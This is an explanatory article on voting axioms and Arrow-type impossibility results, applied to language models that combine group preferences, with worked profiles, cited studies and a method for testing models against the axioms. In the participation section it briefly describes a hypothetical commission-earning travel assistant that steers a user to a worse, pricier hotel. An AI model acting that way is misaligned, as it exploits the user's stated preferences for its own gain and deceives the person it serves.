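# Whether Language Models Respect Voting Axioms When They Combine People's Preferences

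## Voting axioms and the ways a language model can combine preferences

When a group of friends tells an AI assistant what each of them wants to eat and asks it to pick one restaurant, the assistant has to combine their preferences into a single choice. Economists and political scientists call this preference aggregation, and it is the subject of social choice theory. The field dates back to an eighteenth-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who should win when voters disagree. Its main tool is the axiom, a precise condition that people may want any method of combining preferences to meet. One such axiom is that the result should not depend on who holds which view. A language model has no built-in voting procedure, so researchers have to test whether it satisfies a given axiom.

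The method of combining preferences matters even with only two people. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gives an example with invented ratings of five options, which could be restaurants, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

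The additive rule chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings, Σᵢ rᵢ(x), where rᵢ(x) is person i's rating of option x. Here that option is C. The least-misery rule chooses the option whose lowest individual rating, minᵢ rᵢ(x), is highest, which is D. Neither result is an error, because C delights the second person at the first person's expense, while D gives both something middling. Du gave this case to three models and let them choose the method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

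A profile is the full list of everyone's preferences in one decision, here the ten ratings. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns any profile into a winner, a tie or a ranking. An aggregator is anything that turns a profile into a group choice, whether a voting rule or a language model. One term can cover both because, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out, an AI system that receives a request X and the preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of n people and returns an outcome Y is a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y. When the request is fixed, this function is the same kind of object as a voting rule, so the same axioms apply to it. However, a voting rule always returns the same result for the same profile, and a model may not. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose counting how often a system breaks an axiom, because perfect compliance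 is too much to demand.

### Roles for the model

Models enter group decisions in several roles, and the axioms do not bear on all of them in the same way.

Sometimes a person names the rule and the model only has to apply it. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave models a group's ratings and an explanation of a randomly chosen aggregation strategy, then asked for the recommendation. This task has a right answer, and the rule determines which axioms are satisfied unless the model applies it incorrectly.

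In the restaurant case, the model receives the preferences and a request but no rule for combining them, so the aggregation is whatever the model does to produce an answer. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), by the same three researchers, studied this role by comparing models' group recommendations with the results of several known strategies. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) includes a larger version, in which a GPT model received 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings of them and had to select one statement. The axioms matter most in this role because no specified rule guarantees that the answer will satisfy them.

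In an intermediate arrangement, the model selects a rule, which then determines the option. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile let a model select a rule for each group. It selected a different rule for each of four groups that were split into coalitions, including the additive and least-misery rules. Even if each rule has desirable properties on its own, a procedure that switches between rules from one profile to the next may lack them.

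A model can also judge options two at a time, but someone then has to combine the judgments into a ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses such comparisons to study models' own preferences. The judgments do not always fit into one ranking, because they can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

When a model votes, it casts one of many ballots, and a fixed rule counts them all. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) sets up such elections under plurality, Borda and other rules. Because the rule combines the preferences, a biased ballot from the model can change who wins but does not make the count unfair. The open question for a model voter is how its ballot relates to the preferences the experimenters assigned it.

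Finally, models work with preferences that people express in sentences. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) deals with participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which public projects to fund. In one of its tests, the model was given votes in ordinary language instead of numbers. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) concerns a more ambitious use, in which models write new statements meant to represent a group's opinions and predict how participants would judge them. If a model misreads a vote or wrongly predicts a judgment, the error enters before any counting starts, and even a voting rule that satisfies every axiom it can will not correct it.

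### Three ways of counting the same votes

Suppose seven people rank three options.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a over b over c |
| 2 | b over c over a |
| 2 | c over b over a |

Under plurality, each person votes for their favourite and the option with the most votes wins. Option a has three first places, b has two and c has two, so a wins.

Under the Borda count with m options, each person's ranking gives m − 1 points to the first option, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. In this profile, a scores 3 × 2 = 6, b scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9, and c scores 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6, so b wins.

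Head-to-head majority compares the options in pairs, and the option that more people prefer wins each pair. Four voters out of seven prefer b to a, and five prefer b to c. Option b beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner. Option a also loses to c, by four votes to three. The plurality winner, a, therefore loses every direct contest, and a majority of the group ranks it last.

The Borda count and head-to-head majority agree here but can differ in other cases. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it receives across its head-to-head contests (b receives four against a and five against c, for a total of nine), so large margins help it. Head-to-head majority considers only who wins each contest. In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, candidate C beats each of its three rivals head to head, one of them by 11 votes to 10,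 but loses the Borda count to B by 38 points to 44. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether B or C should win.

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. In these cases, the Copeland rule chooses the option or options with the most head-to-head wins.

### The axioms

P = (P₁, …, Pₙ) denotes a profile, and F(P) denotes the set of winning options, which has more than one member when there is a tie. The notation mostly follows *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025), which trained neural networks to imitate voting rules and then checked whether the networks satisfied several of these axioms.

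*Anonymity* holds if the result does not change when people exchange preferences. That is, F(π(P)) = F(P) for every rearrangement π of the people. A rule that counts the manager's ballot twice violates anonymity. An aggregator that ignores everyone's preferences satisfies it, as Bachmann and colleagues note, so a model could satisfy anonymity perfectly even if the preferences had no effect on its result.

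*Neutrality* is the same idea applied to the options. Relabelling the options relabels the result in the same way, so F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)) for every relabelling σ. If all seven voters above swap a and b on their ballots, the Borda winner must change from b to a. An aggregator that favours a famous restaurant regardless of the ballots violates neutrality.

*Pareto efficiency* means that an aggregator never chooses an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Writing x ≽ᵢ y for "x is at least as good as y for person i" and x ≻ᵢ y for "x is better than y for person i", if x ≽ᵢ y for all i and x ≻ᵢ y for some i, then y ∉ F(P). Many texts use a weaker version that applies only when everyone strictly prefers x. The two versions are equivalent when people submit rankings without ties, but they can differ on ratings. In Du's case, option D gives the first person the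 same as B and the second person more, so the stronger version excludes B and the weaker version does not. Both exclude A and E. The stronger version leaves C and D, but it does not settle the choice between them, on which the additive and least-misery rules disagree. Pareto efficiency can also permit an option that is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

*Monotonicity* holds if a winning option still wins when someone ranks it higher and changes nothing else. Formally, if x ∈ F(P), and P′ differs from P only in that one or more people have moved x up, then x ∈ F(P′). *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) also requires that raising a winning option not turn a losing option into a winner. Plurality with a runoff violates monotonicity, though it is hard to imagine wanting a rule that does. Suppose there are 17 voters: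 six rank a over b over c, five rank c over a over b, four rank b over c over a, and two rank b over a over c. Option c has the fewest first places and drops out, and a beats b in the runoff by 11 to 6. If the last two voters instead move a to the top, b drops out, its four remaining supporters go to c, and c beats a by 9 to 8.

*Consistency* requires that if two separate groups each choose the same option, the merged group chooses it too. Formally, let P and Q be the profiles of two groups with no members in common, and let P + Q be their combined profile. If x ∈ F(P) and x ∈ F(Q), then x ∈ F(P + Q). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "reinforcement" for a somewhat stronger version, in which the merged group's winners are exactly the options that won in both groups.

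An option x is a Condorcet winner if, for every other option y, more than half of the voters rank x above y. The *Condorcet principle* is that such an option should be the only winner, so F(P) = {x}. Plurality violates this principle in the seven-voter profile.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that the group's ordering of two options depends only on how each person orders those two. The Borda count violates this axiom. In the seven-voter profile, suppose the three voters who rank a first move c up to second place, and the two who rank b over c over a move c down to last. Every voter still orders a and b as before, but the scores are now 8 for a, 6 for b and 7 for c, so a, which had lost to b, now wins.

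Studies of a single chooser, such as a model that gives its own preferences, use the related condition that adding an option should not change how the chooser compares the others. For example, a chooser that picks x from {x, y} should not pick y from {x, y, z}.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland all satisfy anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency and monotonicity when people submit strict rankings. All three fail independence. Plurality and Borda also satisfy consistency, but both can fail to elect a Condorcet winner. Copeland always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, but it fails consistency.

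### Why no rule meets them all

With two voters and two options, a rule that must always name one winner cannot be both anonymous and neutral. Suppose Ana prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and the rule names x. If the labels of the options are exchanged, Ana's ballot ranks y over x and Ben's ranks x over y, so a neutral rule must now name y. But Ana and Ben would produce the same profile by swapping ballots, so an anonymous rule must still name x.

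Voting rules usually avoid this by allowing ties, which is why Noothigattu and colleagues work with rules that can return several winners. Tossing a fair coin also helps, because it gives Ana and Ben equal chances, and does the same for x and y. An assistant that must recommend one restaurant, and recommends the same one each time, can't use ties or coin tosses, so it has to favour a person or an option.

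Majority rule never ties when an odd number of people choose between two options, but ties can arise with three. Suppose one person ranks a over b over c, another b over c over a, and a third c over a over b. Replacing a with b, b with c, and c with a on every ballot gives the same three ballots, cast by different people, so no single winner can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality.

This three-person profile can also be used to show that consistency conflicts with the Condorcet principle. Doubling the profile gives a group of six. In a second group of three, one person ranks a over b over c and two rank b over a over c, so b is the Condorcet winner. If b also won or tied for the win among the six, consistency would make it a winner in the merged group of nine. But among the nine, a beats both b and c by 5 to 4, so the Condorcet principle makes a the only winner. Hence b cannot win or tie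 among the six. The profile treats all three options alike, so the same argument with the labels rotated excludes a and c, leaving no possible winner. Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner therefore breaks consistency somewhere, so when an aggregator breaks consistency, it is worth checking whether it was following majorities.

The most famous result of this kind is due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published it in 1951. It concerns procedures that turn a profile into a group ordering of the options. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), it states that if there are more than two options, no such procedure satisfies all five of these conditions:

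- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, the group ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person d such that, in every profile and for every pair of options, the group ranks x above y whenever x ≻_d y.
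- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as defined above.

The three-person profile illustrates the reason. Independence requires the procedure to order each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair. Two of the three people prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so deciding each pair by majority produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A sensible person would notice the cycle and reverse one of the three results, but that requires looking beyond a single pair, which independence does not allow. Copying one individual's ranking always works because that ranking contains no cycles. Arrow proved that if the procedure must also respect unanimous preferences, only a dictatorship avoids cycles for every profile.

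An anonymous procedure has no dictator, so anonymity does not help. Every familiar rule fails at least one requirement. Plurality and Borda violate independence, and pairwise majority does not always produce a ranking. Which failure is tolerable depends on the decision. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite a calculation that, for three voters and three options, an anonymous voting rule satisfies independence only between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time.

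Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which don't show how strongly anyone feels. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. Those who disagree can avoid the theorem by using ratings, provided that a 9 from one person means the same as a 9 from another. Du makes this assumption explicitly. Under it, the additive and least-misery rules can both compare two options without using ratings of a third, and both satisfy anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity and consistency, but they choose different restaurants for the same two diners.

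## Choosing which axioms a group decision should meet

Anyone who wants to delegate a group choice must first decide which axioms the result should meet, because no aggregator can meet them all. Requiring a rule to treat voters alike and options alike is not enough to determine the winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three rules that meet this requirement elect different winners. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which follows head-to-head majorities and discards the narrowest one when they form a cycle, elects B.

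The choice of axioms also depends on what the group is asking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes voting from social evaluation, which means judging how good each option is for the group as a whole. Five colleagues who ask an assistant to count their votes want the first, while five who ask what would suit them best want the second. Relying only on rankings is easier to justify for voting than for evaluation, and the economist Amartya Sen argued that good social decisions need more information than rankings provide.

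### Anonymity when people differ

Anonymity protects people from favouritism. A model that can see names, job titles and writing styles could use any of them to give one person more influence than another. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* lists anonymity, with neutrality and unanimity, among the few conditions on which voting theorists generally agree. It defines anonymity as the requirement that rearranging the ballots must not change the probability of any result. Because the definition uses probabilities, it suits a model that does not always give the same answer.

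Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is meaningful for a deployed AI system, partly because a system that ignores everyone satisfies it and partly because a system may affect some people far more than others. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Its stakeholders are educational authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants the answers to feature its own agenda. Strict anonymity would give the institutions eight of the ten voices.

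Unequal stakes are a good reason to depart from anonymity, but it matters when the group decides to do so. *Societal Impact of Computational Social Choice*, a report by Lackner, Mattei and colleagues on an autumn 2025 seminar, describes a vote among parents on moving three grades of an elementary school into one classroom. The school wanted a majority of 60–70% before going ahead, and got 56%. An analysis then found more support among parents of younger children, and the principal went ahead because those parents had more at stake. The principal may well have been right about the stakes, but a parent who voted no could reasonably ask whether anyone would have made the same argument if the younger children's parents had opposed the change. A working group at the seminar concluded that weights should rest on objective criteria and that the group making the decision should set them openly before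 the vote.

Expertise can justify unequal weights too. Suppose a team has to answer a yes-or-no question of fact, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the members err independently. Under Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush's weighted majority rule, which Conitzer and colleagues refer to, a member who is right with probability p should get a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one member of the first kind should outvote five of the second. This reasoning applies only to questions of fact, because nobody is an expert on someone else's preferences, such as what they like to eat.

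Anonymity can also conflict with taking turns. If three of five friends want Thai food every Friday and two want Indian, a majority vote sends all five to the Thai restaurant every week, and each of those decisions satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Pareto efficiency. Bachmann and colleagues describe a proportional standard, under which a group that makes up x% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. The two friends would then get Indian food on two Fridays in five. A rule that does this will usually have to give more weight to whoever lost last week, which violates anonymity on any single Friday.

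### Writing roles into the task

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, show how a delegator can state such differences explicitly. In their model each user i has a utility function Uᵢ, which measures how well an action serves that user, and a priority weight wᵢ ≥ 0. The assistant should choose the action a that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a), subject to a ∈ S,

where S is the set of actions that the organisation's policy allows. Someone outside the model sets the weights. The policy can include rules of precedence, under which the assistant may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, and rules about who may see which information. With equal weights and no restrictions, this is the additive rule.

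Their tests use special cases of the formula. In one, a chief executive wants to halt work on a new model, an engineer wants to continue, and the chief executive's authority decides the outcome. In another, the assistant schedules a meeting and gives everyone equal weight. Yang and colleagues scored 26 models on selecting the right instructions to follow, with a measure that penalises both accepting an invalid instruction and refusing a valid one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 out of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.9 and GPT-5.2 57.1. Models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%.

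These scores measure compliance with a stated hierarchy. Yang and colleagues do not recommend that hierarchy, and they leave the broader problem of preference aggregation to future work. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that people can audit, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

The delegator can still require a form of anonymity when people have different roles. If w is the list of weights the delegator wrote down, the condition is F(π(P), π(w)) = F(P, w), which means the result stays the same when people exchange both their preferences and their weights. Two managers with equal weights can then swap preferences without changing the result, but a swap between a manager and an intern may change it. Nothing about a person other than their preferences and their written weight can affect the result.

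### Participation

Bachmann and colleagues care more about whether people have a meaningful influence, and they take participation as a first step towards guaranteeing it. Participation means that stating a preference never harms the person who states it. If the aggregator F always names one winner, and P₋ᵢ is the profile P without person i, the condition is F(P) ≽ᵢ F(P₋ᵢ) for every i.

Some familiar rules violate it. Suppose 14 people use instant runoff: five rank a over b over c, four rank b over c over a, and five rank c over b over a. Option b has the fewest first-place votes and is eliminated, its four votes go to c, and c beats a by 9 to 5. If two of the people who rank a first stay home, a is eliminated instead, its three remaining votes go to b, and b beats c by 7 to 5. Those two people therefore get their last choice if they vote and their second choice if they don't. Social choice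 theorists call this the no-show paradox.

An AI system can also violate participation by pursuing its own objective with the information people give it. For example, a travel assistant that earns commission could recommend a worse hotel at a higher price after someone says they love sea views.

The additive rule satisfies participation, leaving ties aside. Suppose x wins without Ana and y wins with her. The others' ratings for x add up to at least as much as their ratings for y, so y can overtake x only if Ana rates y higher than x. The same argument covers plurality and Borda, which also add up points. However, Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options and enough voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates participation.

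If the assistant has to choose several options at once, the details of the rule matter more. In the seminar report by Lackner and colleagues, Patrick Lederer explains that when people elect a committee by approving candidates, rules that score whole committees satisfy participation even if groups of people abstain together. Most rules that fill one seat at a time fail it badly. It is computationally hard for voters to work out whether abstaining would help them, so this failure may not lead many of them to abstain, but it can still harm them.

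Like anonymity, participation can be met by an aggregator that ignores everyone, since it returns the same result whether or not Ana speaks. But an aggregator that always gives the same answer violates Pareto efficiency whenever everyone prefers some other available option, so it makes sense to require participation and Pareto efficiency together.

The participation axiom says that no one should get a result they like less by taking part than by staying out. When people write messages, an assistant should sometimes violate this axiom, because a message can contain facts as well as preferences. If someone asks for the steep mountain walk and adds that their knee will probably hold, an assistant might sensibly suggest the valley, even if it would have suggested the mountain had that person said nothing.

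### Neutrality and options with a head start

Without neutrality, a model could keep steering groups towards the options it read about most often. Many apparent exceptions to neutrality disappear if the delegator separates what is allowed from what people prefer. For example, a restaurant that cannot serve someone with a peanut allergy should come off the list before the options are compared, and neutrality can then apply to the rest. Yang and colleagues' set S applies safety limits in the same way.

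The same applies when a group chooses several projects from one fixed budget, because each project's cost also affects what else the group can afford. The sensible requirement is then that if projects swap both their votes and their costs, their outcomes swap too.

The status quo is harder to deal with. A school that requires 60% support for a change violates neutrality, because 44% of the parents can keep the old arrangement but could not have introduced it. Such a threshold can be reasonable, especially if the change is expensive or hard to reverse, or if narrow majorities might otherwise switch back and forth every year. But it gives an advantage to people who benefit from the current arrangement. A delegator who wants the threshold should give the model a number, because an instruction to be careful about change leaves the model to decide how much support is enough.

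A default option also breaks ties like the one between Ana and Ben. Most groups would probably rather favour an option they agreed on in advance than favour a person.

### Pareto efficiency and mistaken agreement

Pareto efficiency looks hard to reject, except when people agree because some of them are wrong about the facts. It requires switching from one option to another only when nobody in the group has a reason to object.

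Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between a day at the coast and a day at a museum. Both rate the museum 6 out of 10 in any weather. Ana rates the coast 10 if it is sunny and 0 if it is windy, and Ben, who surfs, rates it the reverse. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of sun and Ben thinks there is an 80% chance of wind, so each has an expected rating of 8 for the coast, and Pareto efficiency rules out the museum. But they cannot both be right about the weather. If p is the true chance of sun, the coast's expected rating is 10p for Ana and 10(1 − p) for Ben. These add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or less and that person would do better at the museum, as both would at even odds.

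Economists call this spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) says that differences in taste and belief may cancel out and leave only a superficial consensus. An assistant that knows the forecast should tell Ana and Ben and ask them again. Choosing the museum without telling them would also avoid the bad trip, but it would let a model overrule a unanimous group whenever its own information favored another option. That information can be wrong too.

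### Duplicates, merged groups and majorities

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is appealing because people's opinions of a third restaurant should not decide which of two others the group prefers. But it is too demanding when people rank the options. Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the work since Arrow that, in general, a group must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. A group can keep independence if people rate the options on a common scale.

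*Independence of clones* is a more modest protection. Clones are options that everyone ranks next to each other, and adding one should not change whether an option outside the group of clones wins. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26% of the first places, and under plurality the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Borda also violates this condition badly. Clones are rare among restaurants, but a chatbot often gives two answers that differ by only a few words.

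Almost every group should require monotonicity, which means that ranking an option higher can never make it lose. Without it, people who understand the rule have a reason to hide their support for an option, and people who don't may defeat their own favourite by ranking it higher. Groups sometimes accept instant runoff, which isn't monotonic, because it handles clones well, but ranked pairs is monotonic and handles clones well too.

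Consistency matters when someone can decide how to divide people into groups. If two offices each choose the same supplier, a head office that pools their votes should get the same answer. A different choice is sometimes reasonable, as when two parties of four each choose a restaurant that cannot seat eight. Electowiki's *Approval voting* notes that approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, satisfies consistency and participation.

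The Condorcet principle prevents a group from choosing an option when most members would prefer one particular alternative. It should be set aside when some members feel much more strongly than others. If three diners slightly prefer one restaurant but two would be miserable there, following the majority is a poor way to look after all five.

### Ballots and free text

Unlike a ballot, messages to an assistant have no fixed list of options and no fixed place for each preference, so the axioms need some adapting before they apply.

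If nobody lists the options, the model must come up with them. Its choice can then be Pareto efficient among the restaurants it considered even though everyone would have preferred one that never came up. Bachmann and colleagues point out that most AI systems can't feasibly check every possible outcome. A delegator can ask members to suggest options first, so that the list at least comes from them.

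Messages also contain reasons, and combining people's reasons can give a different result from combining their conclusions. Suppose three friends will go to a restaurant only if it is affordable, nearby and good for vegetarians. Each believes that a different one of these conditions fails and the other two hold, so all three would rather stay in. But for each condition, two of the three believe it holds, so a model that follows the majority on each condition will recommend a restaurant that everyone rejects. This violates Pareto efficiency, but it might be good advice if the majority is right about each condition, so it makes sense to check the prices, the map and the menu.

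The reasons people give for their preferences are still useful. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (2026) argues that people form preferences over the features of things more than over the things themselves, and rankings leave those features out. Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel, which a short message can convey.

But people can exaggerate when they describe their preferences in words. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer, where one honestly thinks it deserves 3 and the other two give it 6. By reporting 0, the first person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their honest rating. The median stays at 6 whatever they report. Someone using words can exaggerate in the same way by saying "I can't stand that place" about a restaurant they merely find dull. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it also removes the effect of a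 sincere complaint from someone who really can't stand the restaurant.

An assistant can satisfy anonymity and still give some people more influence because of how they write. Suppose it gives more weight to longer messages. If two people swap messages, the weights move with the messages and the result stays the same, as anonymity requires. But the person who wrote "Thai, please" still has less influence than the one who wrote three paragraphs. Yang and colleagues warn that models may favour assertive wording when users disagree. A delegator who accepts free text should therefore also require that two messages expressing the same preferences have the same effect.

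Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative and usable, and judged in 2024 that open comments met only the first two requirements. They propose having a language model turn each person's comments into ratings or a partial ranking, which an explicit rule can then combine. The axioms apply to that rule but do not cover mistakes the model makes in converting the comments. They are harder to apply when a model does both steps at once. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that existing methods for combining free-text opinions lack the structure needed for meaningful fairness guarantees. Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice with Text*, treat the use of text in collective decisions as a research agenda, which seems to fit the current state of the field.

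### Whether a model should do the aggregating

An aggregator could satisfy every axiom on the list and still be unsuitable for making a group's decisions. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider proposals to have language models summarise public submissions, combine opinions and predict how citizens would vote. They conclude that models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They argue, in part, that some democratic activities are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the results are good. They also object that models are opaque. People who lose a vote can accept the result because they can see that the procedure was fair, but they cannot see this when a model produces the result. Finally, predicting people's preferences treats those preferences as settled, although people change their minds when they argue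 with each other. They do see a role for models in informal public debate, such as helping people find information and hold leaders to account.

Conitzer and colleagues worry instead that developers already combine people's judgments when they train models, often without deliberately choosing a method. They expect a principled method to be fairer, answer factual questions more accurately and win wider acceptance. Most of their proposals concern training, but one applies when a model is in use. The system would generate many possible answers, simulate how a representative set of people would rate them, and use a voting rule to choose one.

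Lazar and Manuali's objections apply fully to that last proposal. The simulated profile could satisfy every axiom even though no citizen had voted or had the chance to change their mind. Defenders of social choice have a better answer on opacity, because people can inspect and dispute an explicit rule. Axioms also help to find faults. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties. A critic can reply that an open count does little for someone whose message the model misread. That is correct, but one remedy is to show people how the model read their message and let them correct that reading before the count.

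The remaining disagreement depends on what is at stake and whether people can refuse the result. Friends who dislike a recommendation can go somewhere else, so an opaque method does them little harm, but citizens cannot opt out of a binding decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a similar distinction in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. They see promise in using AI to explore what a group thinks and where it might agree, but warn against using it to make binding decisions.

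### Matching axioms to decisions

The delegator does not have to choose the axioms alone. *Ranking alternatives from opinions on criteria* (2025) studies how a group can select a voting rule from its members' opinions about the properties a rule should have. *Social Mechanism Design* argues that, in practice, this should not lead to an endless series of votes about how to vote. Schmidtlein and Endriss use axioms to argue for a decision in a particular profile, since no voting rule gives a suitable result for every profile. For most groups, a short list of axioms that everyone has seen before the decision is probably enough. The table gives starting points.

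| Decision | Axioms worth requiring | What to relax or settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Friends choose a restaurant | Anonymity, Pareto efficiency, participation | Remove unsafe and unaffordable options; let strong dislikes outweigh a narrow majority |
| The same friends choose every week | Pareto efficiency, with a fair share of decisions over time | Relax anonymity on single occasions so that people take turns |
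| A team answers a factual question | Neutrality, monotonicity | Give more weight to people with better track records; check the facts even if everyone agrees |
| Colleagues with different authority make requests | Anonymity among people with the same role | Write down the weights, the order of precedence and who may see what |
| Members vote on changing an existing arrangement | Monotonicity, participation | Fix the threshold and any unequal weights before the vote |
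| A group chooses among statements that a model wrote | Anonymity, Pareto efficiency, independence of clones | Accept some violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Citizens make a binding decision | Anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity, participation | Publish the voting rule and keep the model out of the count |

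## Turning an axiom into a test of a language model

A question like "Where should these five people eat?" has no answer key, so a tester usually cannot mark a single recommendation right or wrong. Most axioms avoid this problem because they concern the relation between two answers. For example, if Ana and Ben exchange preferences and nothing else changes, the recommendation should stay the same. Software engineers call checking such a relation metamorphic testing. As *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes it, the tester runs a program, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and reports a failure if the two outputs do not have the expected relation. The same relation can be checked on any number of inputs.

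### The procedure

1. Generate a profile, such as five people's rankings of three restaurants, and put it into a fixed prompt.
2. Make the change that the axiom concerns, and no other.
3. Run the original prompt and the changed prompt twice each, always in a new conversation.
4. Undo any relabelling in the answers, then compare them.
5. Repeat this for many profiles and count the violations.

The table gives the change for each axiom. Pareto efficiency and the Condorcet principle need none, because a single answer can reveal a violation. A dominated option is one that Pareto efficiency rules out.

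| Axiom | Where it applies | Change | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Every profile | Exchange people's preferences | The choice changes |
| Neutrality | Every profile | Relabel the options on every ballot | The choice, translated back, changes |
| Pareto efficiency | Profiles with a dominated option | None | The model chooses a dominated option |
| Condorcet principle | Profiles with a Condorcet winner | None | The model chooses another option |
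| Monotonicity | Profiles where someone can rank the chosen option higher | Move it up on one or more ballots | The model drops it |
| Consistency | Two groups that choose the same option | Merge the groups | The merged group gets another option |
| Independence | Profiles where at least one option loses | Change the ballots but keep everyone's order of a winner and a loser | The loser wins |

It is easy to score neutrality backwards by counting an unchanged answer as a pass. If a model chooses a, and still chooses a after a and b trade places on every ballot, it has violated neutrality, which requires it to switch to b.

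A tester can also easily change two things at once. Each ballot in a prompt has a name beside it and a position in the list. If Ana and Ben exchange preferences, each ballot gets a new name and a new position. To test names alone, the tester should leave the ballots where they are and swap only the names.

For monotonicity, the tester has to run the original prompt first to find out which option to raise. That run might produce an option the model seldom chooses, so the comparison should use fresh runs.

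The choice of profiles affects the result too. Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who trained neural networks to imitate voting rules, drew profiles in four ways. In one, every ranking was equally likely. In the other three, voters stayed close to a shared ranking, preferred options near them on a map, or tended to copy earlier voters. Their findings held across all four, but a language model's results may not. Bachmann and colleagues warn that violation counts depend heavily on the dataset, so a tester should publish the profiles with the result.

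### When an axiom applies

Hornischer and Terzopoulou give each profile a score of 1 if the aggregator satisfies the axiom there, −1 if it violates it, and 0 if the axiom does not apply. The satisfaction degree is the number of profiles that score 1 divided by the number that score 1 or −1. The violation rate is 100% minus the satisfaction degree. If 100 of 1,000 profiles contain a dominated option and a model chooses it in 10 of them, its violation rate for Pareto efficiency is 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 profiles would give 1%, which greatly understates how often the model violates the axiom when it applies.

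An axiom may apply to very few random profiles, leaving few cases from which to calculate a failure rate. With 20 people and four options, if every ranking is equally likely, fewer than one profile in 80,000 contains two options that everyone ranks in the same order. A tester who wants to study Pareto efficiency in groups of that size has to build such profiles on purpose.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three kinds of network on the voting rules plurality, Borda and Copeland, then tested each axiom on 400 profiles to which it applied. For anonymity and neutrality, they tried 50 rearrangements of each profile and counted the profile as a violation if any rearrangement broke the axiom. One network trained on plurality gave the wrong winners for only 4.6% of profiles but violated neutrality on 19.5%. Two of the three kinds of network also violated anonymity often. The third could not violate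 it because it averages the ballots before processing them. All the networks satisfied Pareto efficiency perfectly.

Training on extra examples with the options or voters relabelled did not reliably help more than training on the same number of new examples. Training directly on the axioms worked better, especially when the researchers averaged a network's outputs over every relabelling of the options. The averaging raised one network's satisfaction of neutrality from 72.5% to 100%. That network's average score across five axioms was 87.6%, compared with 81.8% for plurality and 88.6% for Stable Voting, the best existing rule they tested. It satisfied independence on only 41.2% of profiles, though this was still higher than Borda's 37.2%.

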